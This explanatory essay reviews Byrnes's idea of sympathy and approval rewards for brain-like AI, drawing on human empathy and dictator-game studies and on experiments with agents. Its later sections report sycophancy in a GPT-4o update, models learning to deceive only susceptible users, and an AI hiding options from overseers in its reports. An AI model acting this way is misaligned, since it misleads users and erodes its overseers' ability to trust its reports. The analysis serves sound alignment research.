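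In two further studies, the researchers gave people false feedback about their skill. They told some people that they were better than 95% of others at sharing feelings but only average at detached description. This group chose to share feelings 48% of the time in one study and 51% in the other, so the avoidance disappeared. People told the reverse chose to share feelings 22% and 33% of the time. Cameron and colleagues take this as evidence that people avoid empathy because it feels hard. Approval reward could also explain part of the result, because each group had just been praised for one of the two tasks and may have wanted to keep doing it.

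Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025), in *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, repeated the test with 296 Americans and registered their predictions beforehand. For photographs of one person, participants chose to share feelings 34% of the time, almost exactly the earlier figure. For photographs of a group, they did so 53% of the time. Describing a group's appearance turned out to be nearly as much work as sharing its feelings, whereas describing one person was much easier, so effort again seems to be a large part of the explanation. (The groups also showed more varied expressions, which may have made them more interesting.)

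These experiments measured the sharing of feelings, but a person can care about someone without sharing their feelings. Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* reports that people tend to avoid compassion when it seems like a lot of effort, though Cameron suggests it may come more easily towards family than strangers.

Little of this transfers directly to an AI. Working out how someone feels might take it almost no effort, and then it would not have the human reason for declining to do so. A sympathy reward could still give it an incentive to look away, which the card experiments hardly tested.

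### Learning to care about a cartoon

Byrnes guesses that we gradually come to see someone as a friend when they are around while good things happen. Yi Zhang, Leor Hackel and others at the University of Southern California came close to testing this in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, which describes four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. Participants watched scenes of a cartoon character, such as one where it enjoyed itself with a dog or one where it fell off a bicycle. They gained or lost money after each scene, and for some participants the gains reliably followed the character's happy moments.

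Those participants later reported more empathy for the character in new scenes, even after the payments had stopped. They also worked harder for rewards while seeing it happy. In the last experiment they chose gift cards for it, and choosing the card it would like sometimes meant losing points. They were more likely than others to choose that card anyway, or they hesitated longer before choosing another. In *How the Brain Learns to Care*, the university's own account, Wachtel calls the effect subtle but meaningful.

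This is some of the better evidence that a learner can come to value another's happiness for its own sake after that happiness has predicted reward. It is less clear whether pairing happiness with reward would be enough on its own. The participants were adults who had cared about people all their lives, whereas an AI with no social drives would start without that concern. The participants' concern also continued after the payments stopped, but only over the length of an online experiment, and Byrnes expects a learner to drop a desire that no longer predicts reward.

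The same learning could presumably work in reverse. Zhang's group suggests that emotional bonds form less easily in competitive settings, where another person's gain is your loss. If an AI's reward fell whenever a rival company's customers were happy, it might learn to dislike their happiness. People can also learn empathy, or the lack of it, by watching how others react to someone's pain, as Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*.

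### Paying to leave quietly

The clearest evidence that people care what others think, even others who can do nothing for them, comes from *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006). The experimenters gave each of 40 people $10 to divide with an anonymous stranger in the same room. After the 40 had decided, but before the strangers had heard about any of this, the experimenters offered each participant the option to take $9 and leave. The stranger would then get nothing and never learn that there had been any money to share.

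Someone who cares only about how the money is divided has no reason to accept $9 to leave. A selfish person can stay and keep the whole $10, and a generous one can stay, keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Yet 11 of the 40 participants left, as did 9 of 21 in a repeat of the experiment. Dana and colleagues then ran a version in which the stranger would never learn what the participant chose, because any gift would arrive as an unexplained bonus for an earlier task. Only one of 24 participants left.

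They sketch a formula for someone who gives only to avoid disappointing the recipient:

satisfaction = money kept − a × (difference between the gift and what the recipient expects)

Here a measures how much the giver minds the difference between what the recipient expects and what the recipient gets. Suppose the recipient expects $5. Keeping everything yields 10 − 5a, while leaving yields 9, because a recipient who knows nothing expects nothing. Leaving is therefore better than keeping everything when a is above 0.2. If a is above 1, the giver would rather give $5 than stay and keep everything, but giving $5 yields only 5, so leaving is still the best choice.

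By this formula, anyone who gives more than a dollar purely to meet expectations would leave when offered the exit. In the two standard versions of the game, 43 people had planned to give something. Of these, 17 left and gave nothing, while the other 26 stayed and gave about $3.60 on average. Those who stayed must have had another reason, such as wanting the stranger to have the money or wanting to think of themselves as generous, but their choices in the game can't show which.

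Dana and colleagues compare the people who left to someone who crosses the street to avoid a beggar. They also cite an experiment Samuel Gaertner published in 1973, in which a Black caller told white Americans that he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime and asked them to phone for a tow truck. Among those who heard the request, liberals helped more often than conservatives, but liberals were also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

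It is less certain whether privacy changes how much people give. In *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, Winking (2014) ran a larger online version in which people divided $1, with 383 participants in the analysis.

| | Recipient would know | Recipient would never know |
|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues: average gift from $10 | $2.67 | $1.79 |
| Dana and colleagues: gave nothing | 24% | 46% |
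| Winking: average gift from $1 | 19.3¢ | 13.5¢ |
| Winking: gave nothing | 49% | 57% |

Average gifts were about a third smaller in private in both experiments, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. Winking concludes that privacy has at most a minor effect on giving. He found a clearer effect when the recipient would hear about the game only if the gift was zero. In that version, 34% gave nothing, compared with 49% in the ordinary game, and 16% gave the minimum of five cents, compared with 5%. Some people evidently worked out, without prompting, that giving five cents would keep the recipient from hearing about the game.

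People also betray trust more readily when the victim won't know. In Li and Cox's *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, people could either repay someone's trust or keep the money. More of them kept it when the other person wouldn't find out, although the sums were the same in both cases.

### Being watched

Dana's participants were anonymous throughout. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) pooled 134 results from 117 papers to measure the effect of being watched. People behaved more generously or helpfully when others could observe them. The average correlation was 0.14, which is about the difference you would see if 57% of people helped when observed and 43% when not. Individual results varied greatly, and the effect was about half as large outside the laboratory (0.08) as inside it (0.17).

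Onlookers who took no part in the experiment had the biggest effect, 0.35. In one study they stood directly behind the participants. The size of their effect is hard to explain if generosity is an investment in reputation, because fellow players are in a better position to repay a favour but had less than half the effect. Byrnes could explain it more easily, since a stranger looking over your shoulder is bound to raise your arousal. But only 12 of the 134 results involved such onlookers. Being observed also mattered more when it could affect how others treated the participant later, which seems to fit the investment theories.

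People don't always act less selfishly when they are watched. *Green when seen?*, a study whose design the journal reviewed before data collection, found that observation had no effect on whether people conserved the environment in a laboratory task. In *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, Buchanan, McMahon and colleagues (2017) filmed shoppers dividing money, with permission to show the recordings on the internet. Offers were high, and a few shoppers gave everything away, but some kept all the money.

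Pictures of eyes should be an even better test of Byrnes's theory, because a picture can't approve of anyone. If a poster of a face makes people generous, the reward responds to cues as well as to real people's approval. Early experiments seemed to show this, but *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) pooled the evidence in two analyses and found no effect on how much people give or whether they give at all. One analysis covered 26 experiments with about 2,700 participants, according to the British Psychological Society.

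*Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) found that pictures of eyes reduced bad behaviour by 35% across 15 experiments with 2,035 participants. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) replies to critics that the effect may be real in some everyday settings, even though it proved fragile in money-sharing games, and that repeating the games won't settle the matter. He may be right, but for now designers shouldn't rely on experiments with eye pictures as evidence about approval reward.

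### Pride and the local audience

If pride comes from imagined approval, people should feel proudest of whatever those around them value. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues tested this in 16 nations (2017) and then in 10 small-scale societies (2018). According to *Pride*, an overview from the University of California, Santa Barbara, the researchers wrote dozens of short descriptions of a person's skills or actions. In each place, one group rated how well they would think of that person, and a different group rated how proud they would feel in that person's position. The two sets of ratings matched closely everywhere.

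In India and the United States, the team also asked about happiness, excitement and amusement. Once the researchers controlled for these three feelings, only pride predicted the audience's opinion in both countries. They then added descriptions that Indians would admire and Americans wouldn't, and the reverse. Pride followed opinion in people's own country, and where the two countries disagreed, it was no longer related to opinion in the other.

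This supports Byrnes's claim that pride depends on what others value, but the method allows another explanation. People who grow up in the same place share values, so a person might be proud of her honesty, and her neighbours might admire it, because they all value honesty, without anyone imagining another person's approval. The studies also compared pride with average local opinion, whereas Byrnes thinks each person's own friends and idols matter most.

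Sznycer's group theorizes that pride is an estimate of how much more others would value you if you did something, and that it helps you decide whether the act is worth the effort. If so, pride should weaken when you know that nobody will find out, whereas Byrnes hopes for a pride that still motivates in secret. Someone could test whether pride weakens by repeating the survey with the added condition that no one will ever hear of the deed.

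The overview also mentions that a person who moves to a new community has the wrong sense of pride at first and adjusts with experience. In an AI, this adjustment would have both benefits and risks. For example, an AI that moved from its trainers to a company that admired aggressive selling might gradually become proud of selling that way.

### People with too little of one motive or both

Byrnes explains sociopathy, which researchers more often call psychopathy, by low arousal. Since arousal scales the output of his circuit, someone who is hard to arouse would get little sympathy reward and little approval reward, while hunger and most other drives would be as strong as in anyone else. He thinks this explains why sociopaths often play for pity, a habit that the psychologist Martha Stout has described. Most people find it embarrassing to look pathetic, but someone who gets no approval reward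 can use pity without feeling any cost. (Byrnes thinks a second group of people get the same diagnosis because of extreme anger, and he doesn't mean the theory to cover them.)

Some of the clinical evidence fits. *Psychopathy to Altruism* (2018), a review of brain research, places callous criminals and people who take extreme risks for others at opposite ends of a spectrum. Emotional responses are greatly muted in the criminals and stronger than usual in the altruists. Abigail Marsh and colleagues, for example, scanned 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger. They reported in 2014 that the donors' right amygdala, a small region involved in fear and in reading faces, was larger than other people's and reacted more strongly to frightened faces.

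The evidence on psychopathy comes mostly from prisoners, because the standard checklist emphasises crime and antisocial behaviour. By the estimates in the review, about 16% of male prisoners in the United States are psychopaths, compared with about 8% in England and Wales. Researchers have studied "successful" psychopaths much less. According to the review, they range from con artists to leading statesmen, and it would be useful to know whether they are indifferent to admiration or crave it. The evidence on kidney donors has a similar gap, since a strong reaction to frightened faces doesn't show how much the donors cared about being admired.

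A weak amygdala also does not seem enough to remove the wish to empathise. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026), patients with amygdala damage did a version of Cameron's card task, along with healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain. All three groups chose to share a stranger's feelings about equally often, 45% of the time overall. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) reports the same pattern for damage to an area behind the forehead that helps people judge what matters to them, with an overall figure of 42%. These results fit Byrnes's view that social reward originates in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The support is weak, though, because the studies had only 65 and 41 participants, and someone can choose a card out of curiosity.

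People who badly want others' approval but feel little concern for them are harder for Byrnes to explain. One of his readers wrote that a psychiatrist, a partner and a friend had all called her sociopath-like. She reported almost no concern for others and almost no guilt, even after hurting people she loved, yet she had always been extremely sensitive to what people thought of her. If one level of arousal sets the strength of both rewards, both should be weak or both strong. Byrnes's guess that people who are hard to arouse lean towards admiration might explain milder cases, but this reader was easily aroused, and he agreed that the usual theory didn't fit her.

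He offered two explanations, which he stressed were speculation. Perhaps she did feel concern but didn't recognise it, since she has trouble identifying her emotions. Or perhaps other people's pain had so overwhelmed her that she learned early to shut it out. He compared this to litter in a park. You might pick up one wrapper, but if someone has emptied a whole dumpster on the grass, you sit somewhere else. The reader thought the second explanation was partly right. As a child she had found other people's distress exhausting and had learned to suppress it. But she said that even before then, sharing someone's distress had never made her want to help.

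That last remark is a problem for the theory. In Byrnes's model, a learner who feels bad when a friend feels bad should discover that helping brings relief. Her experience suggests that this learning can fail, perhaps because shutting people out brought relief sooner. One person's childhood memory can't refute the theory. But Byrnes can now attribute missing concern to either too little arousal or too much, so no single measurement of arousal could prove him wrong. A fairer test would measure people's arousal when they see someone suffer and, separately, when someone looks at them, then check whether these measurements predict concern and the craving for regard.

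He similarly suspects that narcissistic personality disorder begins with an unusually strong bodily reaction to other people's attention, which would make approval and disapproval unusually intense. If he is right, people can react strongly to being noticed without reacting as strongly to suffering, so a designer can't assume that one arousal setting will control both rewards in the same way.

### When nobody will know

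In the sharing games, about two-thirds of the giving remained when the recipient would never find out. Gächter and colleagues also found that more than half of people obey a pointless rule even when they are alone and obeying comes at a cost. Together, these results make it hard to argue that people behave well only for show. They don't show how much of the remaining giving comes from sympathy, since pride and habit would look the same from outside. As Winking points out, an experimenter also still had to record what participants did, and giving might fall further without one.

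The averages also hide differences between individuals, which matter more for AI than for people. Fewer people gave in Dana's private game than in the open one, but those who did gave nearly as much, about $3.30 compared with $3.50. Privacy seems to have stopped some people from giving without changing how others behaved. A human society can manage with this mixture because the considerate people watch the rest. But if a company trains one AI and runs a million copies, all of them may be considerate, or all may act that way only when others would know.

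The participants were also roughly one another's equals. They had complete control of $10 but almost no power over the stranger's life, and they had learned how to treat others among people who could object. In Dana's formula, the giver can remove the discomfort by giving what the recipient expects or by getting the recipient to expect less. The participants could lower expectations only by paying a dollar to leave. A powerful and persuasive AI could talk people into expecting very little from it.

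Dana and colleagues end with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who uses a ring of invisibility to murder the king and take the throne. They point out that the ring made him invisible but not invincible, and they think an invincible man whom everyone could see would have found it harder to do wrong. Their experiments fit this on a very small scale. The strangers couldn't punish anyone, yet most people still gave something when the strangers would know. Many paid to leave once they could do so without the strangers finding out. An AI that hands its overseers a finished report always has this kind of exit. It can drop an option that would have helped them but been worse for the AI, and they will never be disappointed, because they won't know the option existed.

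## What artificial agents trained on approval or welfare have done

Nobody has built either reward as Byrnes describes it. The closest thing to approval reward in use today is the training of chatbots on human ratings, which has taught them to flatter. The closest things to sympathy reward are found in small reinforcement learners that receive a share of another agent's reward or respond to its estimated feelings. These learners have come to help other agents, sometimes to their own disadvantage, but their environments are too simple for the worst failures of sympathy reward to occur.

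### A chatbot that pleased its users

When a language model is trained on ratings, people (or a second model that predicts their ratings) score its answers. The training then makes the language model more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

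The GPT-4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had seemed beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the effect of the new reward can't be cleanly separated from the effects of the other changes, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment.

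Designers can learn at least as much from how OpenAI missed the problem. Its standard tests generally gave good results, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people were pleased.

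### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

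The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives, and the researchers had set up the chatbot either to flatter them or not to. The table compares people who got flattery with people who didn't.

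| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that an AI had written the reply made a significant difference. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone apologised.

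Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the first version of the study, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. That advantage is modest, but training that rewards ratings would keep pushing the model towards flattery. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. The other person doesn't rate the reply, so an AI trained to earn high ratings has no reason to consider them.

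The human baseline should be read with some caution, because people who win votes on Reddit may be blunter than a friend would be. The models, which included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, are also old, so the 49% doesn't measure the models people use at the end of 2026. The finding that people prefer flattery is likely to last longer, because it concerns the people rating the responses rather than the models.

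In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had earlier found the same incentive in the human comparisons that developers use for training. People tended to prefer answers that matched their own views. Both they and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) went further in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, training models directly on the reactions of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. This is close to Byrnes's prediction that an AI rewarded for outward behaviour will learn the rule together with the exceptions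 that get rewarded. Although the users were simulated, the result is more worrying than ordinary flattery because a developer who sampled conversations at random would mostly see good behaviour.

### Approval that arrives afterwards

A rating depends on what the rater sees, so it resembles Byrnes's secret reward button much more than it resembles pride, and he would expect it to produce roughly this kind of flattery. None of these models received a reward for considering, before it answered, what someone it admired would think of the answer, so the results can't show whether doing so would have stopped the flattery.

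Ratings differ from human approval in other ways. A thumbs-up counts the same whichever user gives it, whereas people care far more about the opinion of someone they admire. Also, a chatbot's training usually ends before a conversation begins, while a brain-like AI would keep learning from every conversation.

One finding does apply to pride. An AI that takes pride in honesty has to imagine a judge, and on the person-first route it learns what that judge likes from real people's reactions. If those people rate flattery above candour, the AI will come to imagine a judge who enjoys flattery, and it will take pride in flattering. Changing when the verdict counts wouldn't correct this. The designers would have to choose people who react badly to flattery, or teach the AI to recognise when a person's reaction is a poor guide to what they value.

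### Breaking a vat to save someone

In an old Chinese story, the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, turned the story into small grid worlds. The agent gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 for every step. The environment gives no points for rescuing anyone. But the agent can accidentally enter a vat and get stuck until the round ends, so it learns that being in a vat is bad. It estimates how bad the trapped person's position would be for itself, and an empathy reward based on this estimate encourages it to help. A separate penalty discourages lasting damage, such as broken vats.

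Here is how often agents with different rewards saved the trapped person:

| Where the person was | Goal only | Goal and damage penalty | Goal and empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the agent's shortest route | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Off to one side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Among several vats, away from the route | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The first row shows that good deeds can be misleading evidence of an agent's motives. An agent that wanted only to reach its goal saved the person 98.7% of the time, because the vat was in its way. Moving the vat to one side showed that the agent had no interest in the person. Adding only the damage penalty made matters worse, because the agent then left the vat intact with someone inside. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) address the same ambiguity more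 generally, and report that they can reliably separate an agent's self-interest from its concern for others by watching it in varied groups.

The sacrifice in Tong's experiment is small. A ten-step detour reduces the agent's reward by a tenth of what it gets for reaching the goal. The researchers also wanted the agent to break as few vats as possible, and they show it taking a longer route to avoid smashing an empty one. But in that layout, agents with the damage penalty left 52% of the vats unbroken, compared with 56% for agents that had empathy without the penalty. The penalty worked well when nobody needed rescuing, but it had no measurable benefit in the hardest case.

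### How much empathy it takes

*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Byrnes's idea of a brief echo. Its agent, a network of simulated neurons, first explores alone. When the agent is in danger, its "negative emotion" neurons fire and its colour changes from green to red, and it learns to link the two. Later, seeing another agent turn red sets off the same neurons. This suppresses a simulated dopamine signal, which recovers when the other agent is safe, so the first agent learns to help.

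The design resembles Byrnes's simpler 2022 account of the echo. It has no friend–enemy parameter and nothing like the "person here" signal.

To help, the agent had to turn away from a goal worth 10 points and lose 1 point for every extra step. Zhao's group varied the strength of the agent's empathy by inhibiting some of its emotion neurons. At 95% strength, the agent helped in every round once its training had settled. At 70% it helped in five to nine rounds out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 20% or below in none. With strong empathy it helped at any distance, while with moderate empathy it helped mainly when the other agent was close.

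The researchers also find that the agent starts helping when empathy makes up more than 0.473 of the total reward. If the agent's own goal is worth 10 points, the other's relief must be worth about 9, because 9 ÷ (9 + 10) ≈ 0.47. The agent helps consistently because its designers made relief valuable enough to compete with the goal, and they acknowledge giving altruism extra weight. The experiment shows that such a reward can produce sacrifice, but not how much sacrifice a designer should ask for.

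The equations also make an agent that doesn't attempt a rescue soon get used to another agent's suffering. The empathy reward is proportional to the difference between the current dopamine signal and the signal the agent expects, and the expectation moves a fifth of the way towards the current signal at every step. If the other agent's distress continues unchanged, the penalty for it therefore shrinks by a fifth at each step, and after ten steps only about a tenth is left (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A rescue still brings a jump in reward whenever it comes. The fading penalty hardly matters in a grid world, but a designer who copied the formula into an AI that runs for years would be building in something like compassion fatigue.

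### Faked distress and free riders

Someone can exploit any agent that responds to displays of feeling by faking them. Zhao's group tested this with a partner that faked distress half the time when it was safe and wandered back into danger after each rescue. Over ten trials of 100 steps, the agent made 124 real rescues and 63 pointless ones. It reached its own goal in only four trials, and its average penalty rose from 12 points to about 61. The pointless rescues stopped when the agent checked whether the partner's surroundings were dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that this worked because the deception was crude. A person who fakes distress to get an AI's attention would usually be harder to check.

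They also tested a game in which three agents share a road with ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4, so each agent does better if another one clears it. Groups with full empathy cleared about 8.5 drifts on average, and groups with none cleared 0.3. A deep Q-network (DQN), an ordinary learning program that also has no empathy, cleared 4.3. The gap between the two systems without empathy shows that the learning method alone has a large effect, so comparing Zhao's agent with the DQN doesn't isolate the effect of empathy.

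An agent with 75% empathy did less work when its partner had 100%, and more when its partner rarely helped. Less empathic agents sometimes cleared no drifts because they were all waiting for one another. Even groups with full empathy cleared fewer drifts, 6.8 on average, when agents could see only the squares next to them, partly because they couldn't see one another's distress.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) deals with exploitation differently. Its agents give part of their reward to others, and adjust the size of each gift to their relationship with the recipient. This is somewhat like letting the friend–enemy parameter vary, which Byrnes would rather keep fixed in an AI. An agent could presumably give less to those who exploit it and still take no pleasure in their losses, but a designer would have to build the two responses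 separately.

### Knowing what the other one wants

Two older designs show how an agent can help wrongly because it misunderstands the other. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, used the golden rule. Their agent imagines swapping places with the other one and asks how well off it would be there. It then chooses actions by a weighted average:

value = β × my own prospects + (1 − β) × my prospects in the other's place

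The parameter β sets how selfish the agent is. In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and each could injure the other by bumping into it. Selfish robots often injured the cat, which removed the only danger to them in the room. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less, but they learned more slowly and survived less well.

In the other test, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. The first battery each of them takes is worth 1 point to them, their second 0.9, and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4 points. If it takes five and leaves four, it gets 4.0 and the human gets 3.4, so the human gains more than twice what the robot gives up. The split was fairest when β was 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with less than the human.

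This works only if both want the same things. As Bussmann and colleagues point out, a robot may enjoy being plugged into the wall, but a cat won't. Tong's group also found that this agent did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to infer another agent's rewards from that agent's behaviour. They tested it in a version of Pac-Man where the player can earn 50 points by harming the ghost. The sympathetic player harmed the ghost less often than a selfish player and won more games, perhaps because always avoiding the ghost is a simpler strategy to learn. It also adjusted its selfishness to the situation. In the smallest maze, the weight on its own reward was 0.27 for moves that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for moves that got the player killed.

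In another game, the agent gave up 1 point to open a door for someone locked inside. It opened the door somewhat less often when the other agent was free and only one of the other agent's pellets was behind the door. Because the benefit then came later, the agent wrongly inferred that the other slightly disliked having the door open. *EMOTE*, a 2023 follow-up by Senadeera, George and colleagues, found a worse mistake in a new game, where an agent using the 2022 method failed to recognise that being harmed was bad for the other agent and harmed it about as often as a selfish agent did. The EMOTE agent did better by learning to represent the other's situation in its own terms, for example by treating the other's pellets as though they were its own. It needs a separate network for each individual it models, which would be a serious limitation in a crowd.

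These mistakes came from poor inference, and a more capable AI would make fewer of them. The failures that worry Byrnes most get worse as an AI becomes more capable, and none of these experiments allowed them to occur. Zhao's agent can't decide to think about something else, because the other's colour triggers its emotion neurons automatically. None of the agents could drug the others or change what they wanted. Researchers often supply even the feelings by hand. In Zhao's demonstration with two small humanoid robots, one called out "Stop it!" when someone bent the other's arm, but the researchers had fed it the other robot's joint signals directly. A more revealing experiment would let an empathic agent choose where to look, and test whether it learned to face away.

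### Considerate by imitation

Language models often seem considerate even though nobody gave them either reward. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes attributes this to their imitation of people.

Some people think a designer needn't copy the brain's social drives, because an AI can learn decency from what people have written. One reader told Byrnes that they would rather the world be ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, than by a person chosen at random. The reader argued that such models can already reason carefully about unfamiliar moral questions.

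Byrnes agreed that language models as people use them today are basically fine, which he attributed mostly to imitation. His main worry is that a different kind of AI will replace them. He also expects reinforcement learning to play a growing part in training language models, which would make imitation less influential. And he expects competition to favour AIs that are more determined and more willing to bend rules, since an AI that works alone among people trying to manipulate it can't be too accommodating.

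The GPT-4o episode gives some support to the second of these worries. The model had learned from human writing like other models, yet one update to its training made it noticeably more eager to please. The models in Cheng's study endorsed users' actions much more often than the people who answered the same questions, which is hard to explain as imitation of human flattery, as an optimist might try to do. The optimist's better reply is that the damage was limited, since GPT-4o became a flatterer, not a ruthless schemer, and OpenAI reversed the change within days.

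How much of this applies to brain-like AI depends on where an agent's decency comes from. OpenAI could return to an earlier, better-behaved version of its model because the model had already learned much ordinary human behaviour by imitation. On Byrnes's account, a brain-like AI would have no such version to return to unless its own reward function had produced one.

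## Using one reward or both, and how strongly

Sympathy reward and approval reward tend to fail in different ways. An AI with only sympathy reward might force pleasure on people, and an AI with only approval reward might flatter them. Byrnes would start from both and hope that each restrains the other. A designer has four main options:

| Design | What it gives the AI | Likeliest failures |
|---|---|---|
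| Sympathy only | Concern for how people feel, whoever gets the credit | Forced pleasure; looking away from suffering |
| Approval only | Pride, and a reason to respect norms and refusals | Flattery; norms that could be almost anything |
| Both, with enemies possible | Concern and pride together | Spite and picking fights, or a bad balance |
| Both, with everyone a friend | Concern and pride without spite | A bad balance; perhaps misreading people |

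### Why Byrnes wants both

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues mainly for approval reward. He can't think of any goal that would help protect the world from somebody else's superintelligence and be safe for an AI to pursue ruthlessly. He therefore wants the AI's motives to include honesty and sincere helpfulness. He thinks these can come only from pride in one's character, which in people grows out of approval reward. An AI with such pride would have a reason not to drug everyone into bliss, even if it could, because it would be ashamed to be the sort of AI that does that.

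Approval reward makes an AI care about whatever its idols admire, and idols can stop admiring kindness. The case for keeping sympathy reward is that it gives the AI a reason to care how people's lives go, whatever its idols admire. Sympathy also extends to people who will never form an opinion of the AI, such as a newborn baby. An AI with only approval reward might still take pride in compassion if it learned from compassionate people, so sympathy reward is partly a backup. Byrnes finds the effects of approval reward harder to predict than those of sympathy reward, and the effects of the two together harder still.

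In his account, one brain circuit produces both rewards, so the circuit has no separate setting for each. An AI with a faithful copy of it would get the rewards in proportions that depend on how it spends its time. It would get more sympathy reward if it mostly watched people who were unaware of it, and more approval reward if it talked to people all day. Programmers could add a setting that strengthens only one reward, but the further they move from the human design, the less they can use human experience to predict the result.

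### Leaving out spite

Byrnes would remove the two hostile rewards by keeping the friend–enemy parameter positive for everyone. He thinks the AI could still stand up to a bully, because it would sympathise with the victim and could work out how to stop the bullying.

The rough formula from earlier suggests that an AI that counts everyone as a friend would also find the bully's enjoyment rewarding. Say the victim feels −8 and the bully +3, and the AI finds them equally arousing. The total is −5, so the AI has a reason to step in. If ten onlookers each enjoy watching at +1, the total becomes +5, and the AI has a reason to let the bullying continue. Byrnes's circuit responds to whomever the AI is thinking about, so the rewards wouldn't add up this neatly, but an AI whose attention wandered over the crowd would see far more happy faces than unhappy ones. A person might well turn against the onlookers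 and find their laughter unpleasant. An AI that can't see anyone as an enemy would have to rely on its pride, or on a principle it had already learned.

Byrnes worries more about the echo, which uses the AI's own feelings to recognise other people's. An AI that has never felt spite might be unable to recognise it, and might mistake someone's gloating for ordinary good cheer. He suggests three remedies: keep spite at a very low level, allow it only during training, or leave it out and repair the AI's perception in some way that doesn't copy the brain. With the first, even slight spite could lead a very capable AI to do a lot of harm. With the second, desires that the AI learned from spite during training might take a while to fade.

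One reader of the *Notes* doubted that anyone can separate the friendly rewards from the hostile ones. The reader's hunch was that whatever leads an AI to form alliances will also lead it to make enemies, and that more capable AIs will increasingly resist attempts to keep the two apart. Byrnes's own guess, that different groups of brain cells handle friends and enemies, suggests otherwise. But the reader is right that removing spite doesn't remove conflict, because an AI that wants a particular future can treat somebody as an obstacle without disliking them.

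Byrnes would also leave out most other human social drives, including love, play, loneliness, lust and the wish to be feared, though he doesn't feel strongly about it. He sees little to gain from adding love, even though people sometimes say that AI must love humanity, because he thinks building it would involve much the same engineering principles as building the two rewards. His one reservation is that if a single AI ended up in charge of the world, anything its values left out, such as laughter or love, might be missing from the whole future unless the AI deferred to people.

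### How strong each reward should be

A toy calculation shows how much depends on the balance. All its numbers are invented. The AI gives every plan a sympathy score and an approval score, and combines them like this:

score = w × sympathy + (1 − w) × approval

Here w is the weight on sympathy, from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Sympathy | Approval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 5 | 4 | 4 + w |
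| Forced pleasure | 100 | −50 | 150w − 50 |

Forced pleasure scores higher than honest help when 150w − 50 is greater than 4 + w, or when w exceeds 54/149 (about 0.36). An AI with w at 0.3 gives honest help a score of 4.3 and forced pleasure a score of −5, so it behaves well.

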